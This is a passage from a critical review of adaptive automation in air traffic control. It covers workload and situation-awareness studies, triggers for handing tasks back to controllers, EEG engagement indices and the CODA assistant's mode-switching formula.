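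There is also a less puzzling way for an adaptive schedule to look good. Supporters often describe its purpose as regulating workload, which can mean keeping it within a narrow range. Suppose that workload runs from 0 to 100 and that the aid helps in both kinds of traffic. The figures below are invented:

| Schedule | Workload in light traffic | Workload in heavy traffic | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
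| Always manual | 30 | 80 | 50 | 55 |
| Always automated | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Adaptive | 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 |

Workload differs least between quiet and busy periods under the adaptive schedule, but it is never lower than under permanent automation. The range is narrower partly because workload stays higher when traffic is light. This is an advantage only if a workload of 20 is harmful and one of 30 is better. Finding out requires measuring what the controller notices, or how well she copes when the aid fails, because a workload measure can't show whether that is true.

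Hilburn concluded that shifting tasks between controller and machine can keep mental workload under control. He also thought designers might have to give controllers less relief than automation could provide, to keep them involved in the task. The workload data support the first conclusion, with the reservations above. The second depends on whether involvement protects performance, and the main evidence for that at the time came from cockpit tasks.

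### Why did controllers feel busier?

In the fixed-level simulations, physiological measures of the controllers' workload and the controllers' own ratings gave opposite results. Jorna suspected that the controllers' assumptions had influenced their ratings. A person who believes that "more tools must mean more work" may give a higher rating when more tools are on the screen, even if the work took less effort. He added that such beliefs can change how people use automation, so they would matter even if they were wrong. He cites a chapter by Hilburn for this, but the experiments it reports, on data-link displays and free flight, did not test it.

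The controllers may instead have been right. They had to read the software's advice, compare it with their own plan and decide which plan to follow. Jorna had anticipated this extra work. It might come in short bursts, which people remember when they rate their workload afterwards but which hardly change an average over a whole run. Workload ratings can also reflect frustration or unease about being responsible for a machine's suggestion. Neither necessarily takes much mental effort, but a controller could reasonably count both as part of the load.

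Unfamiliarity probably contributed. Experienced controllers have spent years learning to find conflicts, and Hilburn warned that experts can carry old habits into a new system where those habits no longer fit. He also noted that controllers develop their own methods, so a tool might suit one controller and interrupt another. If unfamiliarity was the main cause, a study over several weeks should show the ratings falling with practice while the bodily measures stay low.

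A similar disagreement appeared in NLR's experiment on free flight, a proposal to let aircraft choose and change their own routes, with controllers stepping in mainly to prevent a loss of separation. Working controllers handled the same airspace under three arrangements. In one, they directed traffic as usual. In another, aircraft chose their own routes but told the controller before manoeuvring, and in the third, they manoeuvred without warning. Controllers' pupils were 7% wider in heavy traffic than in light traffic. They tended to be narrower in free flight than under conventional control, especially when aircraft announced their intentions and traffic was light.

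In heavy traffic, however, controllers rated their workload lower when aircraft gave no warning than when they did. Hilburn presented this as a disagreement between objective and subjective measures, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The pupil differences between arrangements were only a trend, and the significant difference in ratings was between conventional control and free flight without warning (p < 0.05), not between free flight with and without warning.

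Still, as in the fixed-level simulations, controllers gave higher ratings when the system supplied extra information that should have made prediction easier. Perhaps each extra item felt like something they had to deal with. A message that an aircraft is about to turn saves the controller from being surprised, but people notice the work of reading a message more than the work it spares them.

The free flight experiment also shows the risk of relying on bodily measures alone. Hilburn had expected free flight to make conflicts harder to predict, because aircraft would no longer meet at a few familiar crossing points. He illustrated this with two diagrams of ten aircraft that differ only in the angles at which four of them fly. The second has many more places to watch. If the controllers were tracking all of these places, their effort should have risen, but pupil measurements suggested that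 it had, if anything, fallen. The controllers may have found the task easier than he expected, or they may have stopped trying to predict conflicts and waited for problems to appear. The team measured how well the controllers predicted conflicts, which could help to decide between these explanations, but Hilburn's chapter doesn't report those scores.

Jorna gave a more encouraging example of how little a traffic count shows about workload. NLR also tested free flight with airline crews, who flew through one of Europe's busiest sectors with three times its usual traffic. The crews had displays of nearby aircraft and software that calculated how to avoid them. Their average workload ratings in three successive sessions were about 34, 35 and 29, on a graph whose scale runs to 140. Jorna compared them to sailors on a crowded lake, which looks impossible to sail from the shore, although each sailor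 needs to watch only one or two nearby boats. A controller sees all the traffic, as a person on the shore would, and is responsible for all of it.

Neither kind of measure should automatically take priority. The bodily measures and the faster detection of missing replies are fairly good evidence that automated help reduced the effort controllers had to make. The ratings also matter because, as Hilburn pointed out, a tool can't help a controller who declines to use it. Designers therefore have to take perceived workload seriously even if other measures contradict it.

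### What happened in light traffic?

Some of the fixed-level simulation runs combined light traffic with software that found and solved the conflicts, which is the combination most likely to produce underload. If controllers had become less alert in those runs, they should have been slower to notice missing replies than when they worked light traffic by hand. Jorna reported faster detection with automation and mentioned no exception for light traffic. This is mild evidence against the idea that controllers need the conflict task back to stay alert.

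It is only mild because a quiet simulator run is a poor imitation of a quiet shift. The controllers knew that researchers were recording their eyes and heartbeats. They were using new equipment, and occasionally an aircraft failed to reply, which gave them something to detect. In a real sector at four in the morning, controllers use familiar equipment and may have nothing to detect for hours. How long they have been watching matters, as well as how many aircraft are on the screen.

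A further difficulty, which Hilburn acknowledged, is that controllers so seldom let aircraft lose separation, even in a laboratory, that counting these losses can hardly distinguish one system from another. The missing replies were a sensible alternative measure. But they occurred in a part of the work that stayed with the controller, so they couldn't show whether searching for conflicts by hand for a while makes controllers better at supervising the software that does it afterwards.

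The adaptive study came closer, because controllers on that schedule got the work back whenever traffic was light. To run an equivalent of the engine-monitoring experiment, the researchers could have made the Descent Advisor give bad advice when it returned in the next busy period, then compared how often controllers on the adaptive and always-automated schedules caught it. The benefit they reported was instead lower workload during heavy traffic.

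Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn classified the study in the same way. In their chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua, they listed it as evidence for adaptive aiding and cited the engine-monitoring experiment as evidence for adaptive task allocation back to the human. Because this evidence came from separate studies, they argued that researchers should examine both methods within one kind of work. They then did so in the one-hour experiment with 24 pilots in a simulated cockpit, where the task returned to the pilots was again monitoring engine gauges.

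## Which of the controller's tasks should be automated and handed back?

The Descent Advisor detected conflicts and suggested how to resolve them, so controllers in the Dutch adaptive study gained or lost both kinds of help at once. We can't tell from that study which of the two tasks is better to hand back. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) compared tasks by applying adaptive automation to one stage of the work at a time: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding or acting. Participants did everything else by hand.

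The team expected people to cope better when the machine took over and returned simple tasks, such as searching the display, than when it did the same with analysis or decisions. Laois and Giannacourou reported in 1995 that expert controllers wanted automation to gather data and handle communication, but not to predict conflicts or suggest clearances. In a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury, people using unreliable automation did better when it gave them only information than when it gave them instructions.

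Kaber and colleagues considered the unreliable aid relevant because adaptive automation also comes and goes, sometimes without notice. The comparison is loose, because an unreliable aid gives some wrong answers that look right, whereas an aid that disappears from the screen leaves people with more work but doesn't mislead them.

### The Multitask simulation

The main experiment had 40 university students, with eight in each of four adaptive groups and eight who worked by hand throughout. They used Multitask, a very simplified simulation of approach control, the work of guiding aircraft towards an airport. Five or six aircraft at a time flew towards the centre of a radar display, each taking one to two minutes. Participants had to clear each aircraft to land before it reached the centre or collided with another.

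Clearing an aircraft took two clicks. The first opened a communication link, which took about 7 seconds, and the second issued the clearance, which took another 23. Participants could process several aircraft at once, but they saw the traffic only through a small window that they moved around the display with a keypad. Anyone who looked for other aircraft after the first click had to remember to go back and find the first one. The researchers set the pace so that clearing every aircraft was nearly impossible.

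| Stage | What the machine did when the aid was on | What the participant still did |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Moved the window in an inward spiral, and could lock it onto an aircraft | Chose which aircraft to clear and clicked twice |
| Analysing | Listed all aircraft in random order, with their speed, distance, direction and possible collisions | Moved the window, chose an order and clicked twice |
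| Deciding | Listed aircraft by priority, with possible collisions first and then those nearest the airport | Moved the window and clicked twice, following the list |
| Acting | Issued the clearance automatically after the first click, and showed how far each aircraft had got | Moved the window, chose an order and clicked once |

When the aid was off, participants in all four groups did the whole job by hand.

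They also watched a gauge on a second monitor and pressed a key whenever its pointer left the green zone. The researchers took a poor score on the gauge as a sign that the aircraft were demanding too much attention, so the aid came on when the score fell one standard deviation below the participant's training average and went off when it rose one standard deviation above it. An experimenter made each switch after hearing a beep in an earpiece, and participants got no warning. Each person trained for 55 minutes, not counting breaks, and then did two 20-minute trials.

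### Results with the aid on and off

While the aids were on, the action group seemed to clear the largest share of aircraft, although the differences between groups missed the usual threshold for significance (F(3,27) = 2.76, p < 0.1). The action aid saved participants a click and the need to remember a half-processed aircraft and find it again through the window.

In the manual minutes, the groups differed only in the second trial, when the action group did better than the people who had worked by hand throughout. This is surprising because the action group also had to make both clicks in those minutes. Kaber and colleagues suggest that participants had by then learned how best to use the aid. They may also have started each manual period with more aircraft already on the way to being cleared.

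On the gauge, by contrast, the acquisition and action groups did better than the analysis group while the aid was on (F(3,27) = 3.41, p < 0.05). The analysis group did worse with the aid than without it, probably because reading the table took their eyes and attention off the gauge. In the manual minutes, the type of aid made no significant difference to gauge scores.

This undermined the switching rule, which made sense only if the aid reduced workload. Once the analysis aid came on, participants found it harder to reach the gauge score that switched it off. The analysis group switched significantly less often than the action group. Across all four groups, the aid was on only 26% of the time on average, and one participant never triggered it.

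Participants' ratings of their overall workload did not differ significantly between groups. Those with the analysis and action aids felt more time pressure than those with the acquisition aid, which set the pace of their search.

Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better when the machine takes over and returns sensory and motor tasks than when it does so with cognitive ones, but their results support a narrower claim. Only the action aid stood out for the number of aircraft cleared, and only the analysis aid was clearly worse than others on the gauge. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested another 40 novices, in trials that also varied whether the computer imposed or suggested each switch. While the aid was on, they performed better with help in acquiring information than with help in deciding. The best aid differed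 between the two experiments, but it was not the analysis or decision aid in either.

The comparison between stages has another weakness. To even out workload, the researchers gave the acquisition and action groups five aircraft at a time and the analysis and decision groups six. Someone who can clear three aircraft in a given period clears 60% of five but only 50% of six. This difference could explain some of the action group's advantage over the analysis and decision groups, but not any advantage over the acquisition group, which also had five aircraft at a time.

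Comparing the adaptive groups' manual minutes with fully manual work is also difficult. After a bad minute on the gauge the aid came on, so the adaptive groups may have skipped some of their hardest manual work, while the fully manual group had to get through it. (If people neglected the gauge because they were concentrating on the aircraft, the bias could run the other way.)

### What did participants know about the traffic?

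A participant can clear aircraft quickly without understanding the traffic well, so the researchers next measured situation awareness. They built a more complex version of Multitask that had two airports with two runways each. Participants could slow an aircraft, hold it, or send it to another runway or airport. Two aircraft were in conflict if they came within 3 nautical miles of each other, or if both were within 20 nautical miles of the centre and heading for the same runway.

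The aids changed too. The acquisition aid was a line that swept around the display and showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination for two seconds as the line passed it. The analysis aid was a table that included conflicts, and the decision aid recommended how to resolve them. The action aid handed every aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre to an automated tower, which prevented any further conflicts there.

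In a pilot study with eight people, Kaber, Perry and colleagues paused the simulation, blanked the screen and asked about the traffic. Their paper, *Situation awareness implications of adaptive automation for information processing*, reports that this standard method showed no significant differences between the adaptive conditions. One possible reason is that controllers remember the aircraft that matter at the moment and forget the rest, as Hauss and Eyferth argued in 2003. Questions about all aircraft alike would then mostly test controllers on aircraft they had sensibly ignored.

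*Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) describes a revised method tried on eight more people. Each person did two half-hour trials in every mode, with three pauses per trial. At each pause, an experimenter picked the three most relevant aircraft, starting with any in conflict and then those with recent instructions such as "hold". The experimenter marked their positions on a blank map, and the participant answered nine questions about each aircraft: three on its current state (perception), three on what that state meant (comprehension) and three on what would happen next (projection).

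This time the mode significantly affected perception (F(4,227) = 3.78, p = 0.005). Participants perceived more with the acquisition aid than in any other mode, including fully manual control. Their total scores were also higher with the acquisition aid than with the action aid, perhaps because with the action aid they had little reason to track aircraft that the tower was handling. Comprehension tended to be better in manual periods than in automated ones, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Perry and colleagues reported no significant effect on projection, the part of awareness controllers most need to foresee a conflict.

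The revised method was apparently more sensitive, but the evidence is limited. The researchers used the two methods on different people, so the difference could partly be due to who took part. They also seem to have analysed each pause as a separate observation, because the number 227 in the test is close to 240, the total for eight people with ten trials each and three pauses per trial. Repeated answers from eight people are weaker evidence about people in general than answers from 240 people would be.

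The questions may also have favoured the acquisition aid. The map identified aircraft by position, and the sweeping line showed information at each aircraft's position, but the table listed it by call sign. Someone who had learned an aircraft's speed from the table still had to match it to a place on the map.

For quiet periods, the choice of aircraft is a more serious problem. The danger then is often that a controller loses track of an aircraft that seems to need no attention, and questions limited to the most relevant aircraft would seldom cover it. That limit makes sense when she is busy and has to ignore something.

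### Performance in the awareness experiment

Perry and colleagues also counted aircraft and measured workload with the gauge, again separating the periods when the aid was on from the manual periods between them:

| Measure | With the aid on | In the manual periods |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft cleared | Fewer with the analysis aid than with any other | More in the acquisition and analysis conditions than in the decision and action conditions |
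| Conflicts | More with the decision aid than with the analysis aid | No significant difference |
| Workload | Lower with the action aid than with the analysis or decision aid | Lower in the decision condition than in the acquisition or action condition |

The analysis aid thus hindered participants mainly while it was on. Just after the aids were switched off, participants who had been using the analysis aid cleared more aircraft than those who had been using the decision or action aid.

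Perry and colleagues suggest that people who had relied on the decision aid needed time to start finding conflicts for themselves again. They also suspect that participants waited for the aid to warn them of a conflict before thinking about what to do. Both explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is the difference in how long the aids were on. The decision aid stayed on longer than the others, which the researchers give as a reason why participants cleared so many aircraft with it. If they did not adjust the counts for time, longer automated periods would also produce more conflicts with the aid on, and shorter manual periods would leave less time to clear aircraft without it.

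Workload may have been lower after the decision aid was switched off because of the traffic rather than any change in the participants. If they had followed the aid's recommendations, they would have had fewer conflicts left to resolve. How hard it is to take a task back depends partly on the state of the traffic when the automation hands it over.

Automating the action stage led to some of the best manual performance in the first experiment and some of the worst in the second. In the first, the aid saved participants a click, but they still chose every aircraft. In the second, it handled the aircraft nearest the airports for them. The stage that was automated is therefore a poor predictor of how people perform when the task is returned. It matters more whether they kept dealing with the same aircraft while the automation was on.

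### Choosing a task for a quiet period

A task is safe to return if the controller can pick it up quickly and a lapse would do little harm. It is useful to return if doing it makes her look at the traffic and think about it. Routine actions, such as accepting aircraft from the next sector, are probably safe to return but may not be very useful. In the first experiment, the action group got back one click per aircraft, and nobody tested whether the click improved their knowledge of the traffic.

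Designers have little reason to hand the task of acquiring information back to the controller. They could do so only by hiding data and making her ask for them, which would keep her busy without telling her anything new. Study participants also perceived more when the machine supplied the data than when they worked entirely by hand.

Searching for conflicts looks like a more promising task to hand back. The controller has to compare routes and speeds and think ahead, which builds the kind of knowledge she would need if the software missed something. Neither experiment found that people did especially badly after losing the analysis aid, and the tendency towards better comprehension in manual periods favours returning some work. But a missed conflict is far more dangerous than a late click, so the case for returning this task depends on keeping a separate alarm running in the background.

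Decision-making is probably the riskiest task to automate and hand back. A controller who has been following a machine's choices takes over traffic that it has arranged, and she may not know why one aircraft is holding and another is not. The first Multitask decision aid made this worse by showing the order of priority without the speeds, distances or collision warnings behind it.

The best support for this concern comes from a study of fixed automation. In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a Texas Tech University thesis, 72 people controlled simulated traffic with a collision-detection system that automated one of the four stages. When the system became unreliable, people who had a later stage automated took longer to notice coming collisions than those who had only information acquisition automated. Weaker awareness of altitudes and destinations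 accounted for the delay. The later stages included analysis as well as decisions, so automating conflict search may carry the same risk. However, an unexpected failure is harder on the controller than a planned return, when the system can show her what she now has to do.

In a different control task, however, Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that people had better situation awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. This makes it hard to claim that automating decisions always harms awareness. A designer can still avoid that risk by always leaving decisions with the controller, as in the imagined afternoon shift, and handing only the search for conflicts back and forth.

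Experienced controllers might rank the tasks differently from students. They are used to reading lists of flight data, so a table might distract them less, and they may need less help in spotting conflicts. They also have more to keep track of than the participants did, because neither version of Multitask required participants to separate aircraft by height, and no pilot could misunderstand an instruction. The gauge may also have exaggerated the disadvantage of the tables, because watching a gauge and reading a table both require the eyes. The difference might have been smaller with a spoken task, or with an aid that highlighted conflicting aircraft on the radar display.

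The first experiment also had no quiet periods, since the number of aircraft stayed the same. Participants got work back because their gauge scores had risen, while they still had more aircraft than they could clear. They were already looking at those aircraft when the aid switched off. A controller who has spent twenty minutes watching a nearly empty sector may find the same task harder to resume.

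## How does the system decide when to hand work back?

In the imagined afternoon shift, the system handed the search for conflicts back to the controller when fewer than ten aircraft remained. This trigger measured traffic, although the purpose of handing back the task was to keep her alert. Other triggers come closer to measuring her workload or alertness, but most work only while she is doing something, and in a quiet sector she may do very little.

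A trigger also needs a threshold (the value at which the system makes the change) and a rule for undoing the change later. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) found that few studies explain the choice of threshold, and called for research on when to withdraw support. The withdrawal rule matters most in light traffic, because the system gives work back to the controller by withdrawing support.

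### What each trigger can detect

| Trigger | What it detects | How late | Weakness in light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft count | Traffic | At once, or in advance from flight plans | Treats alert and drowsy controllers alike |
| Scheduled time | Nothing; it assumes that attention slips after a typical interval | No delay, but perhaps the wrong moment | Ignores both the traffic and the person |
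| Task performance | Missed events and slow responses in the real work | After the lapse | Few events to score |
| Secondary task | Spare attention, in theory | After half a minute or so of poor scores | A bored controller can look like a busy one |
| Quality of decisions | Instructions that create new conflicts | Just after the instruction, often minutes before the conflict | Few instructions to judge |
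| Bodily signals | Effort or alertness, indirectly | Typically after some seconds of averaging | A low reading may mean ease, boredom or sleepiness |

An aircraft count is easy to compute, and controllers can see when it is about to cross the threshold. A fixed schedule is even simpler, and in the 1996 engine-monitoring experiment it worked about as well as checking each person's performance before returning the task. But a schedule could return tasks when traffic is heavy, and pilots in the later one-hour experiment showed no measurable benefit from manual periods that came when they were busy. A schedule for controllers would therefore also need a traffic check.

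Performance seems a better guide to the controller's state, but a quiet sector gives the system little performance to measure. Suppose an attentive controller catches 75% of the events she should notice and an inattentive one catches 35%, roughly the rates for manual and automated monitoring in the cockpit experiments. Over ten events, the attentive controller would catch seven or eight and the inattentive one three or four, a large enough difference for a reasonable guess about her state. If such an event occurs every half hour, collecting ten takes five hours, more than twice the normal American limit for one session at the screen. The system must also detect an event itself to know that the controller missed it, and by then it could point the event out to her.

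*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* reports the MINIMA experiment on vigilance. It raises a related objection, that performance shows a problem only "after the fact", when the person's attention has already suffered.

Slow responses are hard to interpret too. IJtsma and colleagues cite field studies of controllers who notice a conflict in light traffic and then wait to see how it develops. This takes a lot of monitoring, so controllers stop doing it when they are busy. A trigger based on response times would misclassify this careful watching as inattention.

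Adding a secondary task, such as the gauge in the Multitask experiments, gives experimenters more behaviour to measure. Kaber and Riley describe an earlier version of that method in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua. The computer called for automation of the main task when a student's score on the gauge fell more than 20% below its usual level, and for manual control when the score recovered. The 20% threshold came from the variation in scores among just four people in a pilot study.

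The computer's messages appeared on the same screen as the gauge. Kaber and Riley suspected that this led students who had to obey the messages to watch the gauge more closely, which would have raised their scores and made them look less busy than they were.

A more serious problem with a secondary task is that a controller who gets sleepy in light traffic may neglect a gauge. The rule assumes that a poor score means too much other work, so the system would take tasks away from someone who already has too few.

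### Decisions that complicate the traffic

Most triggers respond to high workload after it occurs. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017) wanted to prevent it by catching "self-complicating" decisions, which solve one conflict but create another. In *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, they cite a study of real alerts in which about half of the controllers' solutions led to further alerts.

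Before and after each instruction, the software counted the pairs of aircraft on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. It also calculated how many such pairs there would have been if the participant had turned either aircraft left or right instead. An instruction was self-complicating if it added more conflicting pairs than the best of those four alternatives.

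After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition, the system began suggesting solutions to conflicts. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and if they did neither, the system carried it out. Support ended after 30 seconds, whatever state participants were in, and they went back to working alone. This period had worked well in preliminary tests.

Eighteen students and staff from Delft University of Technology took part, and the analysis covers 16 of them. Participants could change only the aircraft's headings. Each run lasted 15 minutes at twice normal speed, with about 11 aircraft in the sector at a time and nine conflicts built into the traffic.

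With the strictest threshold, a single self-complicating decision triggered support, which was on 24% of the time. Participants created about eight extra conflicts per run, significantly fewer than with the most lenient threshold or no support. They also changed headings less often and set off fewer short-term conflict alerts. When the software handled the same traffic alone, there were three extra conflicts per run.

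Their workload ratings, however, did not fall significantly. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, mental demand was slightly lower with the stricter thresholds, but effort and frustration were higher, so the totals barely changed. Median acceptance on a ten-point scale was 7.5 when support came after one self-complicating decision, 7 after two and 8 after three. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.574), although IJtsma and colleagues conclude that stricter thresholds reduced acceptance.

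Participants' comments are more informative than the scores. Some said they had deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses, planning to turn one of them again later. The software treated each instruction as final, so it counted the plan as a mistake and interrupted with a different solution. Participants still accepted about 85% of the suggestions. IJtsma and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with professional controllers, who probably make more elaborate plans. The researchers suggest either leaving decisions to the controller and using automation to combine information, or letting the controller choose the level of support.

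The experiment tested the system in busy traffic. In a quiet sector, a controller who gives no instructions can't give a bad one, so the system would leave her in manual control whether she was watching carefully or asleep. This fits the aim of returning work when traffic is light, but the trigger can't detect whether she should have acted and didn't, or whether having the work back has made her more alert.

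### Measuring engagement from the brain

Bodily signals are attractive for quiet periods because they continue when the controller does nothing. The best-known one for this purpose is an engagement index, which Pope and colleagues calculated from EEG recordings. *AttentivU* gives the formula:

E = β / (α + θ)

Here β is the power of the signal at 11–20 Hz, α at 7–11 Hz and θ at 4–7 Hz. A higher index suggests more engagement. A system designed to keep engagement steady returns a task to the person when the index falls and takes it back when the index rises.

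The frequency bands vary between studies. In the experiment on 15-, 30- and 60-second switching that Scerbo and Mouloua include, alpha extended from 8 to 13 Hz. A 12 Hz rhythm would therefore count as alpha and lower the index, but under the definition in *AttentivU* it would count as beta and raise it. In the switching experiment, power in the three bands did not differ significantly between schedules, although participants' workload ratings did. The experiment had only nine participants, so it may have missed a real difference in EEG power.

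The index can also fall for more than one reason. According to the review *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance*, it declines during long vigilance tasks, but it also rises and falls with task load. A drop could therefore mean that the controller is losing concentration or that most of her aircraft have left.

Another common measure compares theta activity at the front of the head with alpha activity towards the back. *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration* explains that demanding tasks tend to increase the former and reduce the latter. Theta therefore counts as a sign of effort in this ratio and as a sign of low alertness in the engagement index. Some invented values show how the two can diverge (for simplicity, they ignore the differences between parts of the head):

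| State | β | α | θ | Engagement index, β/(α + θ) | Workload ratio, θ/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hard work | 6 | 5 | 9 | 0.43 | 1.80 |
| Drowsiness | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The engagement index falls slightly when the person goes from steady to hard work, even though they are making more effort. A system that returned tasks whenever the index fell could add to the load of someone who was already struggling. This may be uncommon, because beta activity often increases with effort too. The drowsy person has a low engagement index and a workload ratio close to that of steady work, so using both measures would separate steady work, hard work and drowsiness better than using either alone.

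Real signals are also less steady than these figures. *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* notes that the engagement index was unstable when used to adapt games in real time. The paper's own system added thresholds set for each user during calibration.

### Help that stayed off when workload was low

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested an EEG trigger on 12 student controllers finishing their three-year training in Toulouse. The index used frontal theta and parietal alpha, the same kinds of activity as the workload ratio. Each student first controlled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. From these recordings, the software identified which features separated the two conditions for that student and set a personal threshold. On average, it classified 75% of the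 calibration data correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

During the experiment, the software calculated the index from two-second stretches of EEG and averaged it over the past 30 seconds. The team chose 30 seconds with advice from controllers, as a compromise between measuring workload precisely and avoiding frequent switching. Because of the averaging, the index takes about 15 seconds to cross the threshold if workload jumps from well below it to equally far above it. That delay is long in an emergency but hardly matters when deciding whether to return a routine task in a quiet sector.

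When the index rose above the threshold, the radar display showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking, drew a shrinking box around aircraft in a collision alert and hid aircraft that would not enter the sector. The display returned to normal when the index fell again. The students kept all their tasks throughout.

Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display and one without. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five, and the team excluded the transition from the analysis.

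| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| How often help came on | More often in hard traffic than in easy traffic (p = 0.04) |
| EEG workload in hard traffic | Lower with the adaptive display (p = 0.04) |
| EEG workload in easy traffic | No difference (p = 0.95) |
| Time taken to use the controls, adjusted for the number of aircraft | Shorter with the adaptive display (p = 0.045) |
| Overall NASA-TLX rating | Lower with the adaptive display, but not significantly (p = 0.068) |

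The trigger did roughly what its designers intended, but the evidence that it helped is modest. The significant results are all close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the team made several comparisons, which increases the chance that at least one is a fluke. Hiding aircraft also changes what the students see, which could alter their EEG even if the work is no easier. The faster use of the controls is useful support because it doesn't depend on the EEG.

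Aricò and colleagues also argue that keeping help off below the threshold protects controllers from underload. Their experiment could not test this. In easy traffic, it compared a display with help mostly off to one with help always off, so workload was almost certain to be similar. Testing the claim would require a third condition with help always on and a quiet period much longer than five minutes.

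The system can avoid lowering workload further during a quiet period, but it could not have recognised underload if it had occurred. It has a single threshold between easy and hard traffic, so everything below that counts as low workload, including comfortable work, boredom and perhaps the first stages of sleep.

### How the CODA policy returns tasks

Combining triggers may offset some of their individual weaknesses. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that uses traffic, task load and the controller's mental state together. The policy is part of CODA, a European project to develop a digital assistant for controllers. The paper specifies the design but does not test whether it improves performance.

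CODA's assistant may help only with routine work, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, assigning a standard arrival route or preparing to hand a flight to the next sector. The controller always finds and resolves conflicts herself, so CODA would return tasks that are fairly safe to hand back, but not the one that seemed most likely to improve her picture of the traffic.

The assistant has three modes. In Manual, it only monitors and informs the controller. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for her approval. In Proactive-Strong, it starts taking over a task on its own, notifies her and gives her a short time to refuse.

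Three indices determine the mode. T describes the amount and complexity of traffic, and L describes the load of routine tasks. M describes the controller's mental state, which the system estimates from bodily and behavioural signals. A high M means that she has little capacity in reserve or a greater need for support. Each index is 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), and each has a current value and a predicted one. The system combines the two values into a score:

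S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

X stands for T, L or M, and the subscripts c and p mean current and predicted. The weights w_c and w_p add up to 1. A larger w_p makes the system act earlier but rely more on its forecast. The overall score S is the largest of S_T, S_L and S_M, so one high score is enough to trigger help.

The system moves to a more active mode only after S has stayed at or above an upper threshold for a minimum time. It moves back only after S has stayed at or below a lower threshold, typically for at least as long. The waiting times and the gap between the thresholds keep the system from switching back and forth whenever an index fluctuates. Rouse's queueing model used a similar pair of thresholds in the 1970s. Proactive-Strong has higher thresholds than Proactive-Light and requires a sufficiently reliable estimate of M.

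Veyrié and colleagues give no numerical thresholds or waiting times. For illustration, suppose that both weights are 0.5 and that the system moves from Manual to Proactive-Light at a score of 2, after one minute. It moves on to Proactive-Strong at 3 and returns from Proactive-Light to Manual at 1.5, after two minutes. The controller from the afternoon shift might then produce these scores:

| Situation | T now, predicted | L now, predicted | M now, predicted | S_T | S_L | S_M | S |
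|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Traffic falling | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Quiet, controller fresh | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet, controller tired | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

During the rush, S is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, and the assistant offers to take over routine tasks. As traffic falls, S drops to 1.5, and if it stays there for two minutes, the system returns to Manual and the controller gets all her tasks back. The forecast makes this happen sooner, because the two minutes begin while current traffic is still medium. With a lower threshold of 1, the system would wait until every current and predicted value was low.

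If the controller is tired, however, M is 3, so S is also 3 even though traffic and task load are as low as they can be. After a minute, the assistant offers to take over tasks. If the score persists and the assistant's estimate of M is reliable enough, it moves to Proactive-Strong and starts taking them over itself. The formula therefore gives a tired controller with seven aircraft more help than a fresh controller gets in the rush.

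However, Veyrié and colleagues say in a table describing the three indices that a high M can support more automation when T, L or both also indicate demand. Under that condition, the tired controller would stay in Manual, because neither T nor L indicates demand. The formula doesn't include this condition. The six values can combine in 729 ways, and with the illustrative figures, M alone reaches the threshold for help in 54 of them. That is only about 7%, but traffic and task load are both fairly low in these combinations, so they could be common on a quiet night.

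Neither version is clearly safe after a traffic peak. If the controller is worn out, the formula keeps her tasks with the assistant, however empty the sector becomes. The condition from the table returns them when traffic falls, even if she is still exhausted. In the incidents in HindSight, tired controllers lost track of aircraft just after a peak, which suggests that it is risky to assume she has recovered by then.

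The system can also hand work back after a sensor fault. Under the written rules, it switches from Proactive-Light to Manual if the estimate of M becomes unavailable or unreliable, even if traffic is heavy. The accompanying text, however, lets designers choose either mode in that case. Staying in Proactive-Light seems better for a busy controller, because a loose sensor doesn't mean she has time for more tasks.

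### Does a drowsy controller need relief or activity?

In CODA's formula, reduced alertness counts as a reason to take tasks away from the controller. A system designed to hold the engagement index steady would instead give tasks back when alertness drops, as the MINIMA experiment did when controllers' vigilance fell.

Whether the assistant should take over tasks or return them depends on why the controller is disengaged. If she is exhausted, she has less capacity, and taking over routine work leaves more of it for keeping aircraft apart. If she is bored, she has plenty of capacity but little reason to use it, and removing tasks gives her even less. CODA's formula could then create a cycle in which boredom raises M, the assistant takes over tasks, and she becomes more bored. Returning work to an exhausted controller could also backfire, since her mistakes might lower her engagement further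 and bring her still more work.

M combines workload, stress, fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness in one number, which makes it hard to choose between these responses. A controller might score 3 just after handling a difficult rush or after watching an empty sector for an hour.

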